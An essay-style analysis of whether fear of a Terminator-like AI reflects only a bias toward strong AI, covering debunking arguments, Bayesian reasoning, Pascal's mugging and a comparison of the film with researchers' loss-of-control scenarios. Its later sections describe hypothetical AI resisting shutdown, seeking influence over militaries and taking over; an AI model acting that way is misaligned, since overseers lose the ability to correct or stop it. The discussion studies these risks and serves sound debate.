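# Is fear of a Terminator-style AI only a bias toward strong AI?

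## What the bias objection says

Some people warn that a very capable AI could escape human control and turn on humanity. The bias objection is that this warning comes from a bias toward strong AI, meaning a readiness to believe in, fear or dwell on machines that match or exceed human intelligence. If the objection is right, the warning mainly reflects the people who give it and should carry little weight as a forecast. The usual shorthand for the objection is *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film about a military computer that starts a nuclear war.

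The Terminator shorthand appears mostly in passing remarks. The cryptography expert Matthew Green once split the AI safety community into people with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Drezner quotes him and tries to explain the habit in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, a newsletter post apparently from 2023. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Steven Greenhut responded in an R Street Institute op-ed, *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). The title is blunter than the text, in which Greenhut calls his own dealings with a chatbot "downright creepy" and compares a report on misbehaving AI agents to the scene just before the film's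 computer becomes self-aware.

Other speakers blame science fiction in general, without mentioning the film. Landymore, in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*, reports that on a podcast in January 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained of a "science fiction narrative". "Many of us grew up and enjoyed science fiction, but it's not helpful", he said, though he granted that the people he calls doomers say some sensible things.

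Green dismisses the warning without denying any of the premises that anyone has offered for it. Such dismissals are common. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collected more than thirty labels that critics have put on worries about AI, among them "alarmism", "technopanic", "magical thinking", "Terminator-like fantasies", "paranoid" and "Frankenstein complex". Although some of the labels, such as "unrealistic", are criticisms of the claim, many are diagnoses of the person who makes it, and the bias objection grows out of those. Yampolskiy takes a side in the dispute (he likens the denial of AI risk to the denial of climate change), and his list does not show that the critics had only insults to offer. The web developer Maciej Ceglowski, for example, is the source of "nerd Apocalypse" and "AI weenies", but also of some of the arguments that Yampolskiy surveys.

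### The film and the terms

In the film, a company called Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet, a computer network that runs American strategic defence. Skynet becomes self-aware, and when its operators try to shut it down, it decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. (In the 1991 sequel, it does this by firing at Russia, correctly expecting Russia to fire back at the United States.) Its machines then hunt the survivors. When the human resistance is about to win, Skynet sends a cyborg assassin back to 1984 to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born. "Terminator scenario" here means this plot or any other scenario that people dismiss by comparing it with this plot.

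The objection is easy to misread because "strong AI" has two meanings. Here it means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, which many writers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The philosopher John Searle used the phrase in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. A machine could plan better than every living general and still have no inner life. It would be strong AI in the sense used here, but it wouldn't contradict Searle, who rejected the thesis. Skynet has both the planning ability and the self-awareness, so the film makes it easy to confuse the two meanings.

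Some critics attribute fear of AI to a bias toward strong AI in Searle's sense, whether or not they use the phrase. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) attributes part of the present alarm to an innate human tendency to believe that machines think. The columnist recalls that in the 1960s people who knew they were typing to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, still thought it displayed emotions. He also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who objects to words like "thinking" and "understanding" for computer processing, and to accounts of a recent hacking incident in which AI agents "escape" and "scheme". This objection weakens a warning only to the extent that the warning depends on the machine having a mind, and a person can fear what a system does without believing that it has one.

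A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual field. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. It can be mild, as when Greenhut wanted advice on buying a vehicle and his chatbot praised his decision-making skills. He could stop using the chatbot at any time. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. "Rogue superintelligence" combines all three, and the people who warn of it usually count it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

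### The objection as an argument

No author appears to have set the objection out in full. Yampolskiy sorts the objections he knows of into six groups, and although he calls one of them "biased objections", it holds items such as "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders" and "Heads in the Sand", with no entry for a bias toward strong AI. The following version is therefore a reconstruction of a common line of thought, and its wording belongs to none of the people quoted here:

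1. People who warn of a rogue superintelligence do so because of a bias toward strong AI.
2. If people give a warning because of a bias, the fact that they give it is no evidence that the danger is real.
3. Apart from the fact that people give the warning, there is no good reason to take the danger seriously.
4. Therefore, nobody needs to take the danger of a rogue superintelligence seriously.

A remark like Green's states the claim about bias and leaves listeners to fill in the rest. Most will easily supply the second premise, but the third is harder to notice because it is implied by the word "only". To say that a fear is *only* a bias is to say that nothing else supports it. This is a claim about the arguments for the danger, and information about the psychology of the people who make those arguments can't establish it. Without the third premise, the conclusion does not follow, even if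 everyone who has ever warned about AI is as biased as the objector thinks. Philosophers call reasoning that discredits a belief through its origins a debunking argument.

The conclusion is about whether to take a scenario seriously, which is a weaker attitude than believing it. The Los Angeles Times column mentions Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Someone who puts it at exactly 10 percent thinks the odds are nine to one against, but can still think the matter deserves study and expensive precautions. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation takes extinction seriously without believing the predictions of it, which he calls "prophecies". He and his colleagues examined how it might happen through nuclear weapons, pathogens or manipulation of the climate. They concluded that all three would need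 human action and that anyone attempting them would face serious obstacles, but they could not rule extinction out.

The objector can answer someone who believes in rogue superintelligence by arguing that it is improbable. To answer someone who only takes the possibility seriously, the objector has to show that the probability is negligible, or that nobody has given any grounds for assigning one.

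Critics who make the bias objection often also accuse people of bad faith, which is a separate charge. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on technology, calls the mood of September 2026 a panic and adds that political actors have an incentive to amplify fear in an election season. The Los Angeles Times columnist suggests that Anthropic may have put a warning about existential risk into its share prospectus as "doom-bragging", a way to advertise how powerful its product is. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the whole idea of destruction by AI as a story that the AI industry imposes on everyone else. The bias objection is about people who sincerely fear AI, whereas a person who exaggerates the danger for votes or money need not be biased toward strong AI or believe in the danger at all.

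### Three readings of "bias toward strong AI"

A "bias toward strong AI" can mean a tendency to overestimate the prospects of strong AI, a fear taken from fiction, or a habit of focusing on strong AI at the expense of harms that are already here. Critics switch between these meanings, sometimes within a paragraph, but evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others. For example, a survey might find that frightened people watch a lot of science fiction, but that would not show whether their forecasts are too high.

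**Overestimation.** On this reading, people who warn about AI think strong AI is more likely or nearer than the evidence supports. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, makes a similar argument in Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). He describes a "doomsday cult" that has predicted the end of humanity since the early 2000s, before any significant AI existed, and he takes the early date as a sign that the belief never rested on technical facts. The date alone doesn't show that, since every forecast precedes what it predicts and some early forecasts are right. His claim would have stronger support if the believers had kept the same estimate whether AI was progressing quickly or slowly, because that would suggest that evidence doesn't affect their estimate.

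The proper test for bias is a forecaster's track record. Suppose a forecaster gives each of fifty AI milestones a 20 percent chance of arriving by a stated date. If about ten arrive, her forecasts are well calibrated. If two arrive, she has been overrating progress, and if twenty-five do, she has been underrating it. A single miss means little, because a bias is a consistent error in one direction. Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction this way, and Vermeer complains that each of them rests on "critical untestable assumptions". That is a good reason to distrust the forecasts, but it doesn't show that they are too high. Evidence of bias has to come from related forecasts whose outcomes are known, and the objector should be ready to score the sceptics' forecasts the same way.

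Even a proven tendency to overestimate AI would undermine only part of the warning. If people expect strong AI in five years and it arrives in thirty, they were wrong about the date, but that error doesn't affect their claims about its dangers.

Some versions of the objection link the fear to fiction, as Green's quip does. In an aside in Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026), the writer wonders whether a person's stance depends on "how deeply they internalized" *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. The subheading of Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes the broader claim that tales of AI with a will to survive "say more about us than they do about language models".

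The bias objection claims that watching The Terminator makes people more afraid of AI, so it needs causal evidence. A researcher could show the film to a random half of a group of volunteers, then ask everyone how likely an AI catastrophe is. A simple correlation between fear and film-watching would be much weaker evidence, since worried people may seek out such films. Even an effect on volunteers would not show how specialists formed their views. A researcher would have to examine what the specialists read and wrote, and when, to judge whether they would think the same if they had never seen the film.

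Drezner, who writes on international relations and popular culture, suggests how such a bias could arise. People judge a novel problem by the examples that come to mind most easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. History holds very few examples of technology ending the world, so both experts and laypeople draw on films. Ian Hogarth, who co-writes an annual report on the state of AI, cited *Jurassic Park* when he warned about the race to build it. Drezner is surprised that such references aren't more common. His account explains why people illustrate the worry with a film, but a person can form the worry long before choosing the illustration.

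In real cases, it can be hard to tell whether a film caused someone's worry about AI or gave them words for it. In *Cineplexity*, a radio conversation about films and AI (Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow, 2026), Scott Detrow, a lifelong fan of *The Terminator*, says that the film has been on his mind for about two years, and jokes that Cameron and Arnold Schwarzenegger had laid the danger out for everyone. He says that news brought the film back to mind, including reports of AI taking over the control of drones in the war in Ukraine. The film may have caused his worry, or it may have given him words for one that the news had caused. Alan Turing wrote in 1951, thirty-three years before *The Terminator*, that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, so that film cannot be the source of the idea. But he referred in the same passage to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*,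 so earlier fiction may have influenced him.

One form of the objection is about priorities. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun write that worry about the Terminator scenario "distracts us from the very real risks of AI", such as new weapons and lost jobs. They also argue that a takeover is unlikely because AI never evolved a survival instinct. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* makes a similar complaint about extravagant worst cases, citing AI's dependence on power, cooling and scarce chips. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, tells Golding in *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses* that attention is on the wrong problem.

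As of November 2025, Sacks also belongs in this group. DeSoto reports in *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* that Sacks sees the real danger as AI that lies and rewrites history for the people in power. Sacks replaces the comparison to a film with one to a novel, so he is unlikely to object to fictional comparisons in general.

To support the attention reading, a critic would have to find out where research money, news coverage and legislators' time go, and whether they would otherwise have gone to present harms. Some philosophers call the claim that they would the Distraction Argument. People's viewing habits are irrelevant here, and old forecasts are largely irrelevant too, except as evidence of how large the danger is. A critic who says that strong AI gets *too much* attention needs some idea of how much it deserves, which depends on how probable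 and how bad the danger is. It would therefore be circular to use the charge of excessive attention to show that the danger is small. Proving the charge would show that people should give less attention to rogue superintelligence, but would leave open whether they should give it some.

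## When a charge of bias counts against a belief

The bias objection needs its second premise, that a warning is no evidence of danger if people give it because of a bias. The way a person came to hold a belief sometimes does count against it, and philosophers have described fairly exactly when. So we can't reject the premise just because the source of a claim doesn't settle whether it is true.

### Arguing from the person

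The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses speculation that Karl Marx had an agonizing skin disease, which supposedly causes self-loathing, and that his views on alienation came from it. Kahane replies that the diagnosis, even if correct, casts no doubt on those views, and that a critic has to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave. Likewise, someone who began to worry about AI after watching *The Terminator* at the age of twelve may still be right, and a critic has to address their reasons for the worry.

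As Hitchcock explains in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, textbooks use the term "circumstantial ad hominem" when someone alleges that an opponent's position comes from self-interest or a "dogmatic bias", and they class the move as a fallacy. For example, someone might say that Jensen Huang sells the chips that AI companies depend on, so he must be wrong to call the science fiction narrative unhelpful.

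Hitchcock's title shows that he disagrees with the textbooks, and Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* includes examples of legitimate ad hominem arguments as well as fallacious ones. Such an argument is easiest to defend when a speaker asks people to take his word for something. If Huang said that he had seen confidential safety tests and found them reassuring, his financial interest would matter because listeners would have only his word. It would matter much less if he published the tests, since they could then read the results themselves.

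C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, coined "Bulverism" in the 1940s for the related vice of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight to explaining the error. In the passage that Worldview Bulletin reprints, the imaginary Ezekiel Bulver is five when he hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone.

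An AI version would be "Machines won't turn on us, and you only think they will because you grew up on *The Terminator*." The speaker offers a cause for the other person's belief but no reason for his own. Lewis says that Bulverists try to show that the other man has causes while they have reasons (quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). People who fear AI can argue this way just as easily, for instance by telling a sceptic that he only feels safe because he owns shares in a chipmaker.

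Lewis's rule, in the extract at Futility Closet (2023), was to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why he is wrong". His example was a man who believes, after doing his accounts, that he has a large bank balance. Anyone who wants to know whether this is wishful thinking has to check the arithmetic first, and can ask about the man's psychology afterwards if the arithmetic is wrong.

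The rule suits sums, which most adults can check, but arguments about superintelligence are harder, and a reader may have good reason to distrust her own judgement of them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes reading conflicting theories of ancient history that all seemed practically proven. At least some of them had to be wrong, so he decided that he was gullible in that field and would accept what professors of archaeology think. A reader who feels the same about AI should care whether the people who warn of it are reliable. Ballantyne (2015) points out in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of what anyone believes comes from the word of others. It would be strange to weigh their word without asking how far to trust them.

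### What a debunker has to show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* summarises the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways new information can undermine a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think one's grounds don't support it. Suppose a visitor concludes that a wall is red because it looks red. If the painter tells her that he used white paint, she has a rebutting defeater. If she notices a red lamp shining on the wall, she has an undercutting defeater. The wall could still be red, but she can no longer go by its appearance.

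Evidence that the people who warn about rogue AI are biased can only undercut their warning, whereas a proof that no machine could ever outwit a person would rebut it.

Kahane sets out the general form of a debunking argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. The process is "off-track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. Therefore, the person's belief is unjustified.

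If someone decided what to believe by flipping a coin, her belief would be unjustified, and she would have to give it up once she realized how she had formed it. Most off-track processes are less random than a coin. Kahane mentions a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire him just as much for doing the opposite.

In the bias objection, the suspect process might be years of watching films about killer robots. It is easy to grant that this process is off-track, because studios would have made those films whether or not real machines would be dangerous. It is much harder to establish that watching the films caused the fear.

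Saying that someone holds a belief "because" of something does not show that the belief lacks good grounds. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory causes the belief and is also a good ground for it. Every belief has causes, so a debunker has to show that the causes of a particular belief rule out good grounds for it. Kahane imagines that Einstein might never have become interested in physics if he had had more musical talent. His limited talent would then be part of the explanation of why he believed in relativity, but nobody would think less of the theory for that. Similarly, a film might get a teenager interested in computers and so lead her, years later, to the research that alarmed her.

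A belief can also start from a bad reason and gain good ones later. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence about a molecule, but chemists have long had better evidence. Kahane calls this post hoc justification and distinguishes it from post hoc rationalization, in which the off-track influence also shapes the reasons the person comes up with. A critic who thinks that AI researchers are rationalizing therefore has to show that the bias affects how they judge arguments, not just which films they loved as children.

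Even if everyone who fears superintelligence were rationalizing, some of their arguments could still be sound. Kahane distinguishes between whether someone's belief *is* justified and whether it *could be*, perhaps by reasons already available. A debunking argument is complete only if the belief depends on the suspect process and no independent grounds for it remain.

Climate change is a useful comparison. In *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief*, McKenna discusses psychological work suggesting that cultural background drives people's attitudes to politically contentious science such as global warming. If a voter believes in global warming only because everyone in her party does, a critic may be able to show that her belief is unjustified, but that would not weaken the evidence from temperature records.

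According to Kahane, the origin of a belief matters most where people run out of reasons and have to rely on intuition. He is writing about ethics, but his point helps show where a charge of bias could seriously weaken a belief about AI. Whether a machine with a goal would resist a shutdown is a question for argument and experiment. But a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent rather than 1 percent is often relying a good deal on gut feeling, and a long fascination with strong AI could easily have raised the estimate. Bias may therefore be a fair objection to the estimate even if a critic can't fault the argument.

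Kahane also makes a point that helps the critic. People normally look for further support for a view because they already have some reason to think it is true. If their only reason fails, they have little reason to look for another, since nobody has time to investigate every rumour. This is a good defence for someone who has heard about the danger only from a friend who likes science fiction, but a poor one for someone who knows that researchers have published arguments and experiments, because she doesn't have to go looking for them.

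### From possible bias to probable bias

Everyone holds beliefs they would not hold if they had grown up elsewhere or read different books. If that were enough to discredit a belief, hardly any belief would be credible. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) tries to separate harmful influences from harmless ones.

In her main example, a volunteer in an experiment watches a short video and then reads some data on pet therapy for elderly patients. The volunteer finds the evidence overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters later email her to explain that half the volunteers saw a video with subliminal cues that primed them to read the data in a particular way, and that all of those volunteers were convinced. They can't disclose which half she was in.

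The volunteer can't reasonably reply that the data showed her pet therapy works, so she must have been lucky enough to escape the priming. The email has cast doubt on her reading of that data. An experimenter could reasonably give almost the same reply. It is possible that someone primed the experimenter too, just as it is possible that she is a brain in a vat, but she has no evidence of it, whereas the chance that the volunteer was primed is about 50 percent.

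Vavova concludes that people should revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence for it.

This rule applies to both sides of the debate about AI. A critic who says that worried researchers *might* be biased needs evidence that the bias is likely and some idea of its direction, which he could get from surveys or forecasting records. If he has that evidence, a worried researcher can't answer that AI really is dangerous and that she happened to learn the truth from films. Rereading her favourite arguments won't help much either, because a biased reader would probably find them convincing again. She needs someone without the bias to check them, just as the volunteer would want to know how the unprimed half interpreted the data.

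Critics sometimes expect believers to prove they are free of bias before anyone listens to them. Vavova rejects this kind of rule. It would require people to give up confidence whenever they *lack* independent reason to think they are reliable, and nobody can supply such a reason for all their beliefs at once. She agrees with White, who is suspicious of the requirement because it also appears in arguments for general scepticism.

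White and Vavova disagree about why irrelevant influences are disturbing. Both discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school partly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, between statements that are true by their meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on how the world is). Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. White thinks Cohen's worry is really about disagreement, because equally able people reached the opposite view. Vavova answers that a belief can be open to doubt even when nobody disagrees, for example if a dictator has brainwashed the whole population.

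On either account, the pattern that Cohen noticed doesn't show which university had misled its students. Researchers may likewise absorb fear of AI, or confidence that the fear is silly, from the colleagues they spend their careers with. Selection can also make colleagues agree. Philosophers widely agree that the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users any pleasant experiences they liked, refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's suspicion that this agreement partly reflects who stayed in the subject, since many undergraduates aren't convinced but few of those become philosophers. Similarly, people who find the case for AI danger convincing are presumably more likely to take jobs in AI safety than people who find it silly. Agreement among people who work in AI safety, or among those who don't, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

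Kahane warns that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute, and that anyone who uses one should at least check that no similar influence shaped their own view. If both sides were influenced, the charge of bias gives an onlooker less reason to trust anyone's confidence, but it doesn't favour the sceptics.

Most people will never receive anything as clear as the experimenters' email. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) describes what he calls gray cases, where learning about an influence on a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. He argues that the discovery still has practical significance. A researcher who realises that she has always loved stories about robots is probably in a gray case. She need not abandon her view of AI, but it would be sensible to recheck it and to ask someone less fond of robots to do the same.

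### An illustrative calculation

A short calculation shows how much a charge of bias can change an estimate. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates of the danger from AI.

Suppose a listener begins by giving some danger a 5 percent chance of being real. In odds, that is 1 to 19. Then she hears experts raise the alarm. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can be written like this:

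new odds = old odds × (chance of an alarm if the danger is real ÷ chance of an alarm if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If the experts would raise the alarm 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent of the time when it is not, the ratio is 4. The odds become 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17 percent.

A critic now persuades her that these experts would have raised the alarm whether or not there was danger. The ratio is then 1, so her odds return to 1 to 19, or 5 percent. Her estimate falls no lower because she already held it before she heard the alarm, and the critic has only shown that the alarm was worthless as evidence. To bring her below 5 percent, he needs evidence that is more likely if there is no danger. A finding half as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one would lower her estimate to about 2.6 percent.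 In Pollock's terms, an undercutting defeater moves the ratio towards 1, whereas rebutting evidence has a ratio below 1.

Often the listener will only suspect a bias. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the experts would have raised the alarm whether or not the danger was real and that they are as reliable as she first assumed. The probability of an alarm is then 90 percent if the danger is real (half of 100 plus half of 80) and 60 percent if it is not (half of 100 plus half of 20). The ratio is 1.5, which brings her estimate to about 7 percent, so her suspicion removes most of the alarm's effect but not all.

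If ten experts raise the alarm, each alarm has a ratio of 1.5, and the experts reach their views independently, the ratios multiply to about 58 and the probability rises to about 75 percent. But if the experts have all read the same books and would all have spoken up or stayed silent together, ten alarms are no stronger evidence than one, and the listener should stay at about 7 percent. A charge of *shared* bias is therefore a serious reply to anyone who argues from the number of worried experts.

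A charge of bias has no effect on evidence from elsewhere. Suppose the biased experts' alarm is worthless as evidence, but someone without the bias makes a finding that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. That finding raises the probability of danger from 5 percent to about 14 percent (the odds go from 1:19 to 3:19). The finding has to be independent, though. If the biased experts interpreted an ambiguous result, the critic can make the same complaint about it.

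The calculation works the same way for reassurance. If experts say that all is well, and they are four times as likely to say so when there is no danger as when there is, the listener's estimate drops from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent. If she then learns that they would have said so either way, her estimate returns to 5 percent.

There is also reason to doubt the starting figure. A listener who reached 5 percent partly by hearing the same experts for years has already counted their alarm once, so if their bias is proved, she should lower her estimate below 5 percent. Someone who starts at one in a million will rise to only about three in a million after the independent finding. Two people can therefore agree completely about the experts' bias and the finding, and still have estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of thousands.

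### How probable a catastrophe has to be

The probability at which people should take a danger seriously depends partly on the stakes. It makes sense to leave an umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 1 percent, but not to board a plane that has a 1 percent chance of crashing.

Expected value is the usual way to make this precise. A precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > c

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and c is the cost of the precaution in the same units as the loss. As another invented example, take a research programme that would remove one thousandth of the risk of human extinction, and count only the roughly eight billion people alive now. If the probability of extinction is 5 percent, the programme saves 400,000 lives on average. If the probability is one in a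 million, it saves eight. The same programme could be a bargain in the first case and a waste in the second, when the money might have bought vaccines.

How likely a catastrophe must be to deserve attention therefore depends on the kind of attention. Reading the arguments takes an afternoon, and a very small probability is enough to justify that. A worldwide halt to AI development would sacrifice a great deal, including any medical advances AI would have brought, so it needs a much stronger case. Someone who accepts a probability of 5 percent can consistently support the research and oppose the halt.

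The calculation becomes less comfortable when it includes future generations, since extinction would also prevent them from being born. If there would otherwise be ten quadrillion of these people, the research programme saves ten million lives on average, even when the probability of extinction is only one in a million. It seems that if the stakes are large enough, no probability is small enough to ignore.

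Many people suspect a trick here, and the standard way to illustrate it is Pascal's mugging. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the puzzle in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version in 2009. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but his victim can't be completely sure. However small the probability she gives his story, he can name a number of deaths large enough that the expected loss outweighs five dollars. If she goes strictly by expected value, she has to pay him. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite reward makes it rational to wager on God.

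Hardly anyone thinks that she should pay, but philosophers disagree about why not. One proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a limit of one in ten thousand, because a healthy man of fifty-six has about that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it. But people can divide a risk up however they like. A disaster with a one in ten thousand chance of happening each day has about a 30 percent chance of happening within ten years. Another proposal is that the story becomes less credible as the numbers in it grow, so the stranger gains nothing by raising them. A swindler would also tell the same story whether or not he had magic powers, so his threat, like the alarm that would have sounded regardless, gives the victim no reason to change her estimate.

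The puzzle gives a sceptic about AI a good argument in some cases. Suppose someone argues that AI risk deserves attention only because nobody can prove the danger impossible and the future is vast. The same reasoning would support preparing for countless other disasters, including ones that call for conflicting preparations. For example, there is a tiny chance that AI will destroy humanity and a tiny chance that only AI will save it from something else, and no one can say which is larger. Tiny probabilities also leave room for bias, because people have no feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a billion, even though the choice changes the expected loss a thousandfold.

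The comparison with Pascal's mugging fails, though, if the probability is 5 percent or even 1 percent. The research programme saved 400,000 lives on average without counting future people, and insuring against a risk of that size is normal. A sceptic who calls concern about AI a Pascal's mugging assumes that the probability is minute, which the other side denies. But the other side must also justify its figure, since a forecaster who picks 1 percent because it sounds modest may have no better reason for it than for one in a million.

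A subtler version of the worry is about individuals. Even if the overall risk is several percent, the chance that one researcher's career makes the difference may be one in a million or less, so perhaps she is like the person who hands the stranger a wallet. But a single voter or lifeboat donor is in much the same position, and few people think voters and donors are being swindled. Each contributes to a joint effort that has a reasonable chance of achieving something, whereas a thousand people who paid the stranger would have no more reason to expect a result than the first one did.

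## How far the film resembles the scenario researchers describe

The bias objection relies heavily on the resemblance between the film and the scenario researchers describe, because how probable a danger is depends on what the danger is. If researchers were warning about a cyborg sent from the future to kill a resistance leader's mother, people could safely ignore them. The film does resemble the researchers' scenario in some ways, including one that people who worry about AI often deny.

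### Feature by feature

One of the shortest versions of the researchers' argument comes from a writer who thinks the comparison with the film is fair. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, the pseudonymous skluug boils the argument down to two claims. People may eventually create AI that is more powerful than they are, and that AI may not share their goals. Loss of control requires one more thing, which is that people fail to correct or stop the AI in time. Set against that argument, the main features of the film come out like this:

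| Feature | In the film | In the researchers' argument |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence | Characters mention it, but Skynet does nothing very clever | Central to warnings about superintelligence |
| Self-awareness | The turning point of the story | Not needed |
| Malice | Viewers often assume it, but the dialogue gives self-defence as the motive | Rejected |
| Humanoid robots | Skynet's soldiers and its assassin | Not needed |
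| A long war | Lasts for decades, and the humans nearly win | Not needed, and unlikely against a superintelligence |
| Time travel | Drives the plot | Rejected |
| Resistance to a shutdown | Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off | Shared |
| Control of weapons | The military hands it over | Shared as one possibility, but not needed |

In the sequel, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on August 29, 1997. The researchers' argument requires much less than self-awareness. To resist a shutdown, a system has to take into account that somebody might shut it down, but a chess program takes threats to its king into account without any inner life. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) borrows an example from the existential risk researcher Olle Häggström, who asks whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to strike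 its target.

A dangerous AI does not need a metal skeleton like the Terminator's, either. Torres suggests that it could act through any electronic device within its reach, such as laboratory equipment, satellites or the systems that warn of a nuclear attack. But Torres only lists things an AI might use, and their owners try hard to keep intruders out. Vermeer's team at RAND examined particular routes to extinction in more detail and found serious obstacles on all of them.

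The film's long war is a fairly even fight, and skluug notes that there would be no film if the humans had no chance. A superintelligence could by definition plan better than any human general, so it is hard to see why it would need decades to win or would start a war it might lose. In this respect, skluug says, the real danger is "worse than Terminator". By contrast, an AI risk summary published in *The Conversation* says the real risks "in no way resemble" the Terminator, because Arnold Schwarzenegger's character has strength and armour but lacks extreme intelligence. That is true of the cyborg, but it is only a weapon sent by Skynet, the character that corresponds to a rogue superintelligence.

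The film most closely resembles the scenario researchers describe when Skynet resists being shut down. People would never lose control of an AI if they could always switch it off when it misbehaved, so researchers who warn about losing control have to explain why people might fail to do so. One reason is that the AI might resist. The mathematician Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people might fail even without resistance, because a machine may work so much faster than they can follow that they realize too late that they should have turned it off.

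Military power also features in both the film and some researchers' scenarios. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a scenario in which AI systems seek influence and eventually use it against people. The journalist Dylan Matthews summarised this in a Vox article, which said that an AI disaster wouldn't look like *The Terminator* but would be "creepier". Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he counted "controls the military" as a central example of influence, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". In what is evidently his own comment under skluug's essay, Matthews admits that he hadn't seen the film for a while when he wrote the article.

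### Malice, self-defence and indifference

Eden's *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policy makers from the Sapience Project, a London think tank, makes the case against the comparison. Eden says that nearly all scientifically informed accounts of superintelligence reject the "robot uprising" and dismiss aggressive malevolence as a fantasy, warning instead of indifference. People who build a motorway through an anthill have nothing against ants, and a superintelligence might care as little about a city. Eden gives no count to support "nearly all", but he knew the literature well, having co-edited a volume of essays on the subject in which critics answered each essay.

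He describes Skynet as malevolent. In skluug's view, this is a mistake about the film, and the dialogue supports skluug, since neither the first film nor the sequel mentions hatred when explaining why Skynet attacks. In the first film, a character says that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the sequel, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet fights back.

Skynet's motive fits neither side of Eden's contrast between malevolence and indifference. A malevolent AI would want to hurt people as an end in itself, and an indifferent one would hurt them as a side effect of some other project. Skynet kills people because they could stop it, much as a burglar might shoot a witness he has nothing against. Researchers do warn about this. Eden himself cites the view that self-preservation may be a basic drive in advanced AI, and an AI with such a drive could attack people for the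 same reason. One of his examples of indifference, the sea mink, is also closer to the burglar's deliberate killing than to the anthill. He writes that people hunted the species to extinction without setting out to exterminate it, but the hunters did mean to kill each mink.

The film shows deliberate killing without hatred but leaves out accidental destruction. Researchers take both seriously. Someone who knows only the film may conclude that an AI with no reason to fear people would be harmless. Eden is right to correct that impression, though he misdescribes Skynet.

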